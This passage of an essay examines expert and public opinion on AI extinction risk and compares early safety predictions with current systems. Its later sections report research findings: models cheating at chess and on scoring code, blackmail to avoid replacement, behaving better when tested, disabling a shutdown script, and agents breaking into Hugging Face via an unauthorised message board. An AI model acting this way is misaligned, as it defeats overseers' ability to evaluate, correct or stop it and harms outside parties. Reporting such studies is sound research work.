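The mechanism in the letter is Good's intelligence explosion, and the employees had new evidence of how soon it might happen. Stephanie Chan, who has worked in AI for a decade, commented on the letter's website that the technology kept surprising her however often she revised her predictions. A forecaster who is repeatedly surprised in the same direction has been revising too little, so Chan's remark is a good reason for her to make larger revisions.

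The signatories included Dario Amodei and four of his co-founders at Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Signing was therefore safe, and not signing may have been awkward at Anthropic. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports approving statements from both companies. Employees of AI companies know more than outsiders about unreleased systems, but colleagues in one company mostly know the same things, so a thousand signatures from them are not all independent evidence.

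They also disagreed about what they were asking for. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberately pacing AI would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to reacting in panic during a crisis. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who has since left, said he signed to help establish "common knowledge", a phrase the Center for AI Safety had used three years earlier.

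Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who considers extinction a serious possibility, was delighted by the letter. Writing as thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, he said it showed unmistakably that many employees were terrified. He also praised the drafting because it let people sign without endorsing any particular view of the risks. But if people who weren't terrified could comfortably sign, the signatures aren't evidence of terror. By signing, more than a thousand people who build these systems did indicate that they thought losing control of them was a real enough risk to prepare for. In 2009, the AAAI panel had wanted to reassure the public about that risk.

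Hinton was still working on the subject in September, when he briefed Congress. The same month Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a public warning that AI could kill everyone. Fortune (2026) reports that his post had more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's very similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's, on leaving Anthropic in February 2026, had about a million in two days. Fortune's writer thought the argument had hardly changed but was reaching far more people. A hundredfold increase since February is what Whittaker's theory would predict. But in those months the public also learned that AI agents had broken out of a test and attacked a real company, which is a sensible reason to pay more attention to a warning one had ignored before.

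## Surveys of AI researchers and the public since 2012

Surveys also reach people who would never sign an open letter or resign over AI, and a few pollsters have asked the same question before and after ChatGPT. AI researchers already reported a fair amount of concern about misaligned AI before 2022, and their estimates of the danger have risen only a little since. This suggests that language models did not create the concern. But researchers now expect advanced AI much sooner, and the public has become more worried about AI in general.

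### Researchers since 1972

Donald Michie, a leading British AI researcher, polled 67 computer scientists in Britain and America in 1972. About half of those who answered his question on an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines thought the risk negligible, and most of the others thought it substantial. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) quotes Michie's one sentence on this result, from *Nature*. He didn't report how many people answered or what they thought would go wrong, so the poll can't show that they feared misaligned goals. But worry about a machine takeover was far from rare in the field 50 years before ChatGPT.

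Müller and Bostrom ran a survey between November 2012 and May 2013. They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a system that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", and told respondents to assume that it would exist one day. Respondents divided 100 percent probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The average for the worst outcome was 18 percent. But 115 of the 170 replies came from attendees of two conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted, and these two groups averaged 18 and 24 percent. Respondents among the hundred most-cited AI researchers averaged 8 percent, and those from a Greek professional society averaged 6.

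AI Impacts, which Katja Grace leads, has surveyed researchers four times since then. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the 2016 survey, and AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* gives early results from the second. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, describes the third, from October 2023. AI Impacts ran the fourth in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian financial news site Portfolio.hu discusses the results of the fourth survey in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

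These surveys kept Müller and Bostrom's five outcomes, the last of which was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". From 2022 they also included a direct question about the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Survey | Who received it | Replies (response rate) | Chance of the worst outcome | 50% chance of HLMI by |
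|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Two conferences, a Greek AI society, the 100 most-cited AI researchers | 170 (31%) | Extremely bad: mean 18% | 2040 |
| 2016 | Authors at two machine learning conferences | 352 (21%) | Extremely bad: median 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | Authors at the same two conferences | 738 (17%) | Extremely bad: median 5%. Extinction or disempowerment: median 5% | 2059 |
| October 2023 | Authors in six leading conferences and journals | 2,778 (15%) | Extremely bad: median 5%, mean 9%. Extinction or disempowerment: median 5%, mean 16.2% | 2047 |
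| December 2024 | Authors in the same six | 2,052, of whom AI Impacts kept 1,580 (10%) | Extinction or disempowerment: median 10%, mean 18.3% | 2042 |

The apparent delay from 2040 to 2061 comes at least partly from a change of definition. AI Impacts defines HLMI as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is much harder than doing most jobs as well as a typical person, the earlier survey's definition.

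As Grace notes, the median probability that researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome was already 5 percent in 2016, three years before GPT-2. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports another survey from before ChatGPT, sent in 2019 to a similar group that included people who had answered in 2016. It drew 296 replies, and according to AI Impacts, the median on a similar question was 2 percent. In October 2023, five months after the one-sentence statement on extinction, the median for an extremely bad outcome was 5 percent, the same as in 2016.

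The share of researchers who gave that outcome at least a 10 percent chance fell from 48 percent in 2022 to 38 percent in 2023. (IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* gives the later figure.) AI Impacts had added four more conferences and journals in between, so the fall may only mean that it surveyed different people. Still, the answers show little sign of the alarm of spring 2023. The mean of 9 percent in *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* is also close to the 8 percent that the most-cited researchers gave ten years earlier on nearly the same question.

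AI researchers' support for safety research grew mainly before ChatGPT's release. In 2016, 49 percent wanted society to give it more priority, compared with 69 percent in 2022 and 72 percent in December 2024. The 2016 survey also included an excerpt from Stuart Russell's argument that a highly capable machine with a slightly wrong objective could be dangerous. About 70 percent of respondents thought it pointed to at least a moderately important problem, but 63 percent thought working on it at the time was less valuable than working on other problems in the field.

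### How a median can stand still or double

The median first clearly increased between October 2023 and December 2024, when it rose from 5 to 10 percent on the extinction question. The increase probably doesn't reflect a large change of opinion.

The median is the answer of the person in the middle when all the answers are in order. Most people answer a question like this with a round number, so the median tends to stay on one round number for years and then jump to the next. Suppose that a hundred researchers answer as follows (the numbers are invented). Twenty-five say 0 percent, thirty say 5, thirty say 10 and fifteen say 50. The median is 5 percent, and the mean is

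$$\frac{25 \times 0 + 30 \times 5 + 30 \times 10 + 15 \times 50}{100} = 12$$

If the fifteen most worried people raise their answers from 50 to 80 percent, the mean rises to 16.5 percent, but the median stays at 5 percent and the share of people answering 10 percent or more stays at 45 percent. If six people instead raise their answers from 5 to 10 percent, the mean rises by only 0.3 points, but the median doubles to 10 percent because 51 people now answer 10 percent or more.

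The real answers are spread out in a similar way. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which put the extinction question to 241 language models, compares them with the 1,321 researchers who answered the same version in 2023. The middle 90 percent of the researchers' answers run from 0 to 70 percent. A minority with very high answers therefore pulls the mean far above the median. (The models probably got their 10 percent partly from reading about such surveys, as the paper acknowledges.)

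The mean answer to this question rose from 16.2 percent in 2023 to 18.3 percent in 2024. In 2023, 41 to 51 percent of researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance, depending on which of three versions of the question they saw. In 2024, with the versions combined, 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance, and 26 percent gave at least a 25 percent chance. The doubled median is therefore consistent with a modest shift among researchers whose answers were already near the middle.

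### The dates moved further

The expected date of HLMI hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, though GPT-3 came out in that period. It then moved 12 years earlier in a little over a year, and another five years earlier by the end of 2024. Sandkühler and colleagues put the first shift at 13 years, which implies a slightly later date for 2022 than AI Impacts first announced. HLMI was expected 45 years after the 2016 survey, 37 years after the 2022 survey, 24 years after the 2023 survey and 18 years after the 2024 survey.

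These are the years when the aggregate forecast reaches 50 percent, and individual forecasts vary enormously. But the direction of change is clear, and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) also attributes a significant change in how experts saw progress to ChatGPT. Language models thus led researchers, roughly as they had led Hinton, to change their minds mostly about the date.

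The wording of the questions helps explain why the expected date of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved so much earlier while estimates of the danger barely changed. The question with five outcomes tells respondents to assume that HLMI exists, and the main extinction question sets no deadline. Someone who now expects HLMI in 2035 instead of 2070 can therefore leave both answers unchanged, provided they never thought the extra 35 years to prepare would reduce the danger.

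The researchers' dates are not very consistent, however. AI Impacts asked some of them when machines would be able to take over every occupation, instead of when machines would outperform people at every task (HLMI). The date they gave for occupations was 2164 in 2022, 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024. The 2024 date is 56 years later than the one for HLMI, though the two events sound nearly the same. Both dates moved much earlier after 2022, so the change seems real even if neither date deserves much trust.

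More recent surveys use still other definitions. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, gives a median date of 2050 among experts for artificial general intelligence (AGI), assuming it arrives this century. Its definition requires AGI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In October 2026, Cybernews, a news site, asked 103 AI researchers about a system that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22 percent of them thought such a system already existed.

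### Who replies

Nine in ten of the researchers AI Impacts invited to take its survey in December 2024 didn't respond. If researchers who worry about AI are more willing to respond, the results will overstate how worried researchers are.

Müller and Bostrom suspected that sceptics were less likely to answer their survey. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and critic of AI, refused to fill it in, telling them that the questionnaire was biased and a waste of time. They picked 28 people at random from those who hadn't replied, wrote to each personally to press for an answer, and got three more replies. Two of the three expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than their colleagues did. This doesn't suggest that most of those who hadn't replied were sceptics, but three people are too few to tell us much.

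AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) went to 18,459 working addresses. It paid participants, which should attract some people who have no strong feelings about the subject. Sandkühler and colleagues found that most groups of researchers replied at similar rates. This check can detect a sample with too many students or too few women, but not whether opinions affected who replied among researchers with similar careers.

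In December 2024, about 760 researchers gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10 percent chance. Even if everyone who didn't reply would have given a lower figure, these 760 would be nearly 4 percent of those invited. The true share must be between that and well over half. The 760 alone far outnumber the people who had ever belonged to the Singularity Institute's circle.

A constant bias would matter less for the trend, since it would affect every round alike. But the response rate fell from 21 percent in 2016 to 10 percent in 2024. If those who stopped replying were mostly uninterested, the small rise in 2024 could have occurred without anyone changing their mind. The 2024 survey may also be biased in the other direction, because it probably included too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the places where AI Impacts finds its addresses.

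Insiders who speak publicly are an even less representative group. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes twelve interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released in 2026 by the nonprofit Palisade Research. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at two of these companies, put the chance of extinction at about half. Palisade says that it found people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and that safety teams are overrepresented.

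### What the wording does

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to asking researchers for the probability of extinction at all, because the question promotes the idea that AI is an extinction threat. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace answers some of the complaints about wording. Everyone who completed the survey got two questions about outcomes like extinction, drawn from four versions, and in 2023 the median was 5 percent on three versions and 10 percent on the other. But all four mention extinction, so the similar medians don't answer the objection.

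Surveys that let people name their own worries provide better evidence for the objection. Portfolio.hu mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern. The two results are compatible, since someone can give extinction a 10 percent chance and still worry more about surveillance. In AI Impacts' own 2024 survey, 46 percent thought that powerful AI with badly set goals deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, and 83 percent thought the same of false information such as deepfakes.

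The wording of the question also matters a good deal. In 2023, the version that asked about extinction caused by people's inability to control advanced AI had a median of 10 percent. The general version, which covers that cause and every other, had a median of only 5 percent, even though extinction from one cause can't be more likely than extinction from any cause. Different people saw the two versions, so no respondent gave contradictory answers. The difference in the median from mentioning loss of control was therefore as large as the change from October 2023 to December 2024.

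In 2023, respondents gave a mean probability of 16.2 percent when asked about extinction or disempowerment alone, but they gave the worst outcome a mean of 9 percent when dividing 100 percent among five outcomes. If anything, the second figure should be higher, because that question assumes high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has arrived. People seem to assign less probability to the worst outcome when they also have to consider four others.

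Changing the definition of catastrophe affects the results even more. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their answers between them. The 272 experts thought that 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if business went on as usual. These estimates are less alarming given that a loss of 100 billion dollars, about the cost of a very bad hurricane, could count as catastrophic.

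### Experts as forecasters

AI researchers have a poor record of predicting progress in AI. Müller and Bostrom warn that forecasts tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, regardless of when they are made. In 1972, some respondents to Michie's survey expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years. In 2006, at a conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, 41 percent of respondents said machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 percent said it would take more than 50 years.

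Recent forecasts may underestimate how fast AI is improving. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when an AI model would succeed 80 percent of the time at software tasks that take an expert eight hours. The median expert said 2030, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments) said 2028. When the survey began in April 2026, the best model managed tasks of an hour and a half. If that length keeps doubling about every four months, it will reach eight hours in early 2027, after just under two and a half doublings.

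Many of the researchers also haven't studied the subject. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, only 21 percent of the experts surveyed had heard of instrumental convergence, the main argument for the danger. An estimate of 5 percent from someone who hasn't heard that argument doesn't reflect a judgement of it, and he might find it persuasive or quickly see what is wrong with it.

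For these reasons, the medians are poor evidence of how dangerous AI is, but much better evidence of what researchers believed in a given year. They show that the typical researcher in 2016 already thought there was some chance of a catastrophe.

### The public

The public was worried before ChatGPT too. In 2015, Monmouth University asked Americans whether they were worried that machines with artificial intelligence could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, and 44 percent said they were at least somewhat worried. In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, 55 percent did. The polls were eight years apart, so the increase can't be attributed entirely to ChatGPT.

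The Pew Research Center's polls show more precisely when the public mood changed, although they are not about extinction. Pew asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who were more concerned was 37 percent in 2021 and 38 percent in December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT came out. It rose to 52 percent by August 2023 and was still about 50 percent in 2025. This pattern fits Edesess's explanation well, because concern rose suddenly in the months when people first talked to chatbots or read about them.

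The more dramatic figures come from polls with no earlier round for comparison. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults. Fifty-three percent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63 percent that it would become too advanced for people to control. Yet 85 percent of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Answering "somewhat likely" commits respondents to very little, and it's hard to believe that half of Americans expect AI to destroy humanity in the way they expect ordinary events.

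NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, from September 2026, reports that 83 percent of Americans want to regulate AI or slow it down, and that 65 percent think American companies should pace development even if China doesn't agree to. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, commissioned the poll. "Regulate or slow down" is also easy to agree to, since it includes everyone who wants any rules at all.

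The public expects slower progress in AI than the people who build it, but is more pessimistic about its effects. In Pew's 2025 survey, 56 percent of AI experts but only 17 percent of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) finds a similar gap but less optimism in both groups, with 33 percent of practitioners and 10 percent of the public favourable about the long term. The public's median date for the eight-hour software tasks was 2037, seven years later than the experts'. Most people's unease therefore can't depend much on Good's intelligence explosion. They worry about false information and jobs, and probably also, more vaguely, about machines getting out of hand.

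In the Cybernews poll of October 2026, 30 percent of the researchers thought it very plausible that an AI capable of improving itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another third thought it somewhat plausible. Nearly half still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026), which appears to cover the same poll, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, 34 percent of researchers preferred faster progress and 34 percent preferred slower. Opinion may have shifted between the surveys, but the two questions differ and 103 people is a small sample.

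### Papers, staff and headlines

Research on AI safety was growing well before ChatGPT. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers, nearly all peer-reviewed, found in searches up to November 2023. The number of papers per year had been growing since 2016, which they attributed partly to the spread of deep learning. Journals and conferences take a long time to publish papers, so ChatGPT can have had little influence on most of these.

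But their definition of safety is very broad and includes work on making systems "robust". The largest of their eight groups deals with noise and outliers, such as how to train a classifier on wrongly labelled pictures. The smallest, on undesirable behaviour, contains the work closest to Yudkowsky's and Omohundro's concerns, such as how to build a system that lets people correct it. They also left out online forums like LessWrong, where much of the discussion of misaligned AI took place. So most of the growth in their count comes from ordinary engineering.

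Stephen McAleese, writing on LessWrong, estimated that about 400 people worked full time on AI safety in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025. The number doing technical work doubled, from 300 to 600, and the number in policy and other non-technical work grew fivefold. The totals depend on which organisations he classes as working on AI safety, but the growth is too large for those choices to explain. The number had already grown many times over before ChatGPT, from the twenty or so people Grace had found around Silicon Valley in 2009, and it nearly tripled in the three years after.

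The press was also interested before chatbots. Altmetric, a company that tracks mentions of research online, ranked the paper on the 2016 survey as the 16th most discussed paper of 2017. Coverage since then has come in waves. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) says anxiety about AI reached new highs in the week Coxon resigned. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article from the same month, dates the start of this wave to late July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-in. It says the people warning of catastrophe had seemed to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years.

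Researchers' opinions didn't closely follow these waves. In 2023, when newspapers widely reported the warnings, a smaller share of researchers than the year before gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance. The median estimate of the chance of extinction rose in the December 2024 survey, during what Bloomberg describes as the doomers' lean years.

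## How the early predictions compare with the systems that were built

In August 2026, a few weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company, Luke (2026) wrote on LessWrong that the incident had a lot in common with what the AI safety community had been predicting since the 2000s. The early writers foresaw several faults that engineers now find in AI systems, but they were mostly wrong about when advanced AI would arrive, who would build it and how.

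All the statements in this table predate 2015. "Wrong" means that a deadline passed or that developers succeeded in a way the statement ruled out or dismissed.

| Statement | Date | Observed by October 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good: an ultraintelligent machine by about 1978 | 1962 | Nothing close by 1978 | Wrong |
| Yudkowsky: powerful nanotechnology by 2010, with extinction the likely result | 1999 | No such technology | Wrong |
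| Yudkowsky: his institute's AI passes human level between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | 2001 | The institute built no such AI | Wrong |
| Yudkowsky: AI may come from working algorithms that nobody deeply understands | 2006 | Developers train models whose workings they can explain only in small part | Borne out |
| Yudkowsky: hoping for intelligence from trained neural networks resembles alchemy | 2006 | All the leading systems are trained neural networks | Wrong |
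| Yudkowsky: getting a machine to do what people mean is a major technical challenge | 2006 | Models understand most requests but don't always act on them | Undecided |
| Omohundro: AI will resist being switched off unless carefully designed | 2008 | Some models disable a shutdown script in tests, often under unclear instructions | Undecided |
| Omohundro: an advanced system will protect its measure of success from corruption | 2008 | Models often cheat on their scores | Wrong so far |
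| Yudkowsky and colleagues, Bostrom: a dangerous system will behave well until it is powerful | 2010–14 | Models behave better when they think they are being tested, but none is known to have waited for power | Undecided |
| Yudkowsky: a small team with a deep insight builds AI in a basement | 2011 | Large companies build it in very large data centres | Wrong so far |
| Legg: companies or governments may panic and start an arms race | 2011 | Several companies are racing | Borne out |
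| Legg: even odds of human-level AI by 2028 | 2011 | Experts disagree about how close it is | Undecided |
| Bostrom: machines will achieve goals in ways their programmers would hate | 2014 | Common on a small scale | Borne out |

Anyone who picks the rows can change the totals, so the reasons for each verdict matter more than the count.

### Working algorithms that nobody understands

Yudkowsky (2006) comes closest to a specific prediction of how the later systems were built. He describes a path to catastrophe in which researchers build AI through an "accretion of working algorithms" without deeply understanding how the combined system works. He compares this to natural selection, which produced human intelligence by keeping whatever mutations happened to help. Later in the chapter, he says that neural networks are opaque and hard to make more transparent, and that faster computers make it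 easier to combine poorly understood techniques.

Companies now build language models in much this way, as Yudkowsky and Soares pointed out in 2025. Researchers can trace some of a finished model's internal steps, but not enough to explain how the whole model works. Yudkowsky described this approach 16 years before ChatGPT, but only as one possible path, and he gave no date or probability.

In the second half of Yudkowsky's scenario, the researchers wrongly believe that their AI will be friendly. He wrote that not knowing how to build a friendly AI isn't deadly in itself, if you know that you don't know. The heads of several leading companies have signed a statement that AI might cause extinction, so they can hardly be certain that theirs will be friendly, yet they are still building it. Yudkowsky expected ignorance of the danger to be the main problem and seems to have underestimated competition.

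In the same part of the chapter, Yudkowsky mocks the early researchers who believed that a layered neural network would be intelligent if they trained it by backpropagation, which works out how much each connection contributed to an error. He thought their wishful thinking was closer to alchemy than to civil engineering. All the leading AI systems of 2026 are layered neural networks trained by backpropagation. Yudkowsky kept the remark when he reused part of the chapter in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, his contribution to a later collection, and the philosopher Colin Allen quoted it in a response published there.

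Yudkowsky's defenders say that he was criticising the researchers' reasons and never claimed that neural networks couldn't work. The chapter can be read that way, but his blog post of December 2008 fits that reading less well. *[SEQ RERUN] Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* summarises the post as saying that to make progress, you need to truly understand what you are trying to make. A commenter replied, "No you don't," because machine learning routinely produces algorithms that people don't understand and that outperform other methods. The commenter was right. The chapter had warned that AI might be built without understanding, while the post said that progress required it, so either outcome would have agreed with one of them.

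He was also wrong about the importance of computing power. In 2006 he called it "an extremely questionable assumption" that large computers are what make AI possible. He imagined a promising prototype whose developers raise 100 million dollars of venture capital and buy a thousand times more computing power. He doubted that this would make it anything like a thousand times more intelligent, though he admitted he couldn't calculate the increase. He may have been right about that, but smaller increases were enough to turn GPT-2 into something people would pay for.

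Yudkowsky added that only missing knowledge separates us from dangerous AI, whereas a nuclear weapons programme needs large, visible installations such as centrifuges. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, put the largest AI data centre at about 946 megawatts in September 2026, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. The treaty Yudkowsky now wants would be much harder to enforce if he had been right.

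### Cheating on the score

In 2025, Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research tried something close to Omohundro's example of the chess robot. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, they told language models to win against a strong chess program and gave them access to the computer running the game. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37 percent of games, for instance by editing the file that stored the positions of the pieces. R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, tried in 11 percent. The researchers had not suggested cheating to either model. Some older models cheated only after the researchers told them that normal play wouldn't work.

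METR found similar behaviour in more useful work. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 exploited the scoring in 39 of 128 attempts (about 30 percent) at a set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts at a broader set of software tasks. The model could usually see the scoring code in the research tasks, which probably explains most of the difference. When METR asked it to make a program run faster, o3 found the correct answer that the scoring code had already computed, and returned that answer. METR later asked the model ten times whether its user would want such behaviour, and it answered no each time.

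Wiener, Yudkowsky and Bostrom had all warned about machines that follow the letter of an instruction but not its intent. Most of these warnings came after a program had already behaved this way. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, which invented and rated its own rules of thumb, produced a rule that earned a top rating by adding its own name to the discoveries of other rules. Anyone who knew the field could have expected more such behaviour without believing that AI would ever be dangerous.

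Yudkowsky in 2001 and Omohundro in 2008 also argued that an advanced system would have reason not to cheat in this way, because it would care about real traffic or real chess, not the number in a counter. They may yet be right about much more advanced systems. But the models that cheat today can already explain why their users would object.

### Behaving better under observation

Aengus Lynch and colleagues published *Agentic Misalignment* with Anthropic in June 2025. They put 16 models from several companies in charge of email at a fictional firm. In one scenario, the model reads that an executive is going to replace it that afternoon and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of runs. In another version, the researchers told it to consider first whether the situation was a test. It attempted blackmail in 55.1 percent of the runs where it concluded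 the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of the runs where it concluded the situation was a test.

The scenario gave the model few other ways to avoid replacement, so the high rates are weak evidence of how it would behave in ordinary use. The model also sorted the runs itself, and the ones that looked like tests may have differed in other ways, so the comparison isn't a controlled experiment.

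*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Bronson Schoen and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI, gives better evidence of cause and effect. The researchers trained o3 not to take covert actions, such as withholding information that its user needed. They report that the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent across a wide range of tests. But the trained model also wrote more often in its reasoning that it might be being tested. When the researchers removed these remarks, covert actions became more common, so part of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests.

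Engineers learn less from a test if the system can recognise it, which is the practical problem the early writers described. This isn't yet the treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well in order to gain power later. No model is known to have done that, and these models produced text, which researchers could read, saying that they might be in a test. Their training data also included a great deal about AI tests, so a model that recognises one may simply produce the kind of answer that usually passes.

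The evidence for Omohundro's prediction about the off switch is mixed. Palisade gave models arithmetic problems and warned them that a script would shut the computer down before they had finished. o3 disabled the script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 when the instructions also told it to allow itself to be shut down. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about which instruction took priority. When they told the models that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems, the resistance disappeared. Palisade later reported that some other models, including Grok 4, still sometimes interfered under clear instructions. Either confusion or a system's own reasons for continuing can prevent a shutdown, but confusion is easier to correct.

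### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents taking part in a test of their ability to attack computer systems broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated at OpenAI's invitation or with its cooperation, and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked more than to steal the answers.

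This fits the early arguments in an important respect. The agents had a limited aim, a better score, and without being given a wish for power, they pursued it by getting access and information that nobody had given them. Omohundro said a chess robot would behave this way.

In other respects the attack on Hugging Face looks quite different from the early predictions. The early writers mostly imagined a single system, but this attack involved many copies working together. Their task was already to break into computers, so to go wrong they only had to choose the wrong target. They also acted while people could still stop them, whereas Bostrom's system waits until nobody can. This is only partly reassuring, because OpenAI didn't work out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

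### Whether machines know what people mean

In 2006, Yudkowsky considered the objection that a clever AI would surely know that its programmers hadn't meant it to cover the galaxy with smiling faces. He answered that the programmers don't give the AI the code to check, because "The code *is* the AI." A machine that does what people mean would need code for that too, and writing it would be a major challenge.

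In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett argues that GPT-4 should count as progress on specifying human values in a form that people could use. Writers at Yudkowsky's institute had often said that this was hard because human values are complex, and GPT-4 can tell its users which outcomes are good and which are bad about as well as an average person. Barnett says he is not accusing the institute of thinking that AIs wouldn't understand human values. His argument is more careful than that of the many people who have since concluded that Yudkowsky expected machines to misunderstand us and that GPT-4 proved him wrong.

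Nate Soares, one of the people Barnett had in mind, replied that he could only half see how the argument worked unless he had once claimed that getting an AI to understand ethics was a hard part, which apparently neither of them believed he had. Barnett's distinction partly answers him, because a machine that understands values might still lie about them or stay silent, while one that reliably reports them is a useful tool. Yudkowsky and his colleagues gave little sign of expecting such a tool so soon, or as a by-product of training on text. Mainstream researchers failed to predict it too. In 2015, for example, Selman was still waiting for a program that could work out why a ball had crashed through a table made of Styrofoam.

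But o3's ten answers to METR support the point Yudkowsky did make in print. The model had cheated even though it could say that its user wouldn't want it to.

### Other people's scores

In April 2022, Yudkowsky posted an essay in which he treated extinction as almost certain and suggested that people could at best "die with dignity". Two months later, Ben Garfinkel argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) that nobody should give Yudkowsky's estimates more weight than those of other clever people who had spent a long time on the subject. Garfinkel works on AI governance and takes the danger seriously, but he put the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a few percent.

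Garfinkel begins with the 1999 nanotechnology forecast. Yudkowsky thought it virtually certain that somebody would deliberately misuse the technology, and he wanted superintelligence to arrive first. Garfinkel understands this to be a large part of why the institute was founded. He next discusses the forecast that AI would arrive around 2008 or 2010. The institute also began work on a programming language called Flare. According to its documentation, Flare would solve problems that no other language realistically could. As late as 2005, Yudkowsky seems to have thought that a very small team of brilliant people could build AI using his theory.

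Garfinkel acknowledges that he picked bad examples and that a full review would be more favorable. He also estimates about a 50 percent chance that he will have to correct something.

One reply compared the first two examples to digging up somebody's school essays. Yudkowsky was barely twenty in 1999, and he has long disowned whatever he wrote up to 2001. Another commenter answered that disowning a prediction doesn't remove it from your record. That seems right, particularly when the prediction helped to launch an institute. But his forecast for AI covered a 15-year range ending in 2020, and he called it "only a guess" that depended on funding, so the error is smaller than the single date suggests.

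Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected to the method. In a new field, he wrote, "a mixed track record is the price of entry", since only people who make large claims can make large mistakes. He would correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence and still take his ideas more seriously than most people's. Another commenter pointed out that the exact probability can matter a lot. If AI is 99.99 percent certain to kill everyone, preventing a deadly pandemic saves the future in only one case in 10,000, but at 50 percent it does so in half of cases. Yudkowsky is worth reading for the reason Ngo gives, though Garfinkel's argument is a good reason not to adopt Yudkowsky's probabilities.

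The debate with Hanson lets us compare Yudkowsky with someone who was forecasting at the same time. Their book includes their 2008 posts and the transcript of a 2011 in-person debate. In 2023 a reviewer on LessWrong went through its roughly 700 pages looking for claims that events had since tested, and asked which man's followers would have been more surprised.

Yudkowsky was closer to right than Hanson about Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand as millions of logical statements. Hanson admired it, while Yudkowsky thought it understood almost nothing about the real world. Yudkowsky was also closer to right about brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain and running it on a computer. Hanson thought emulation was slightly more likely to come first.

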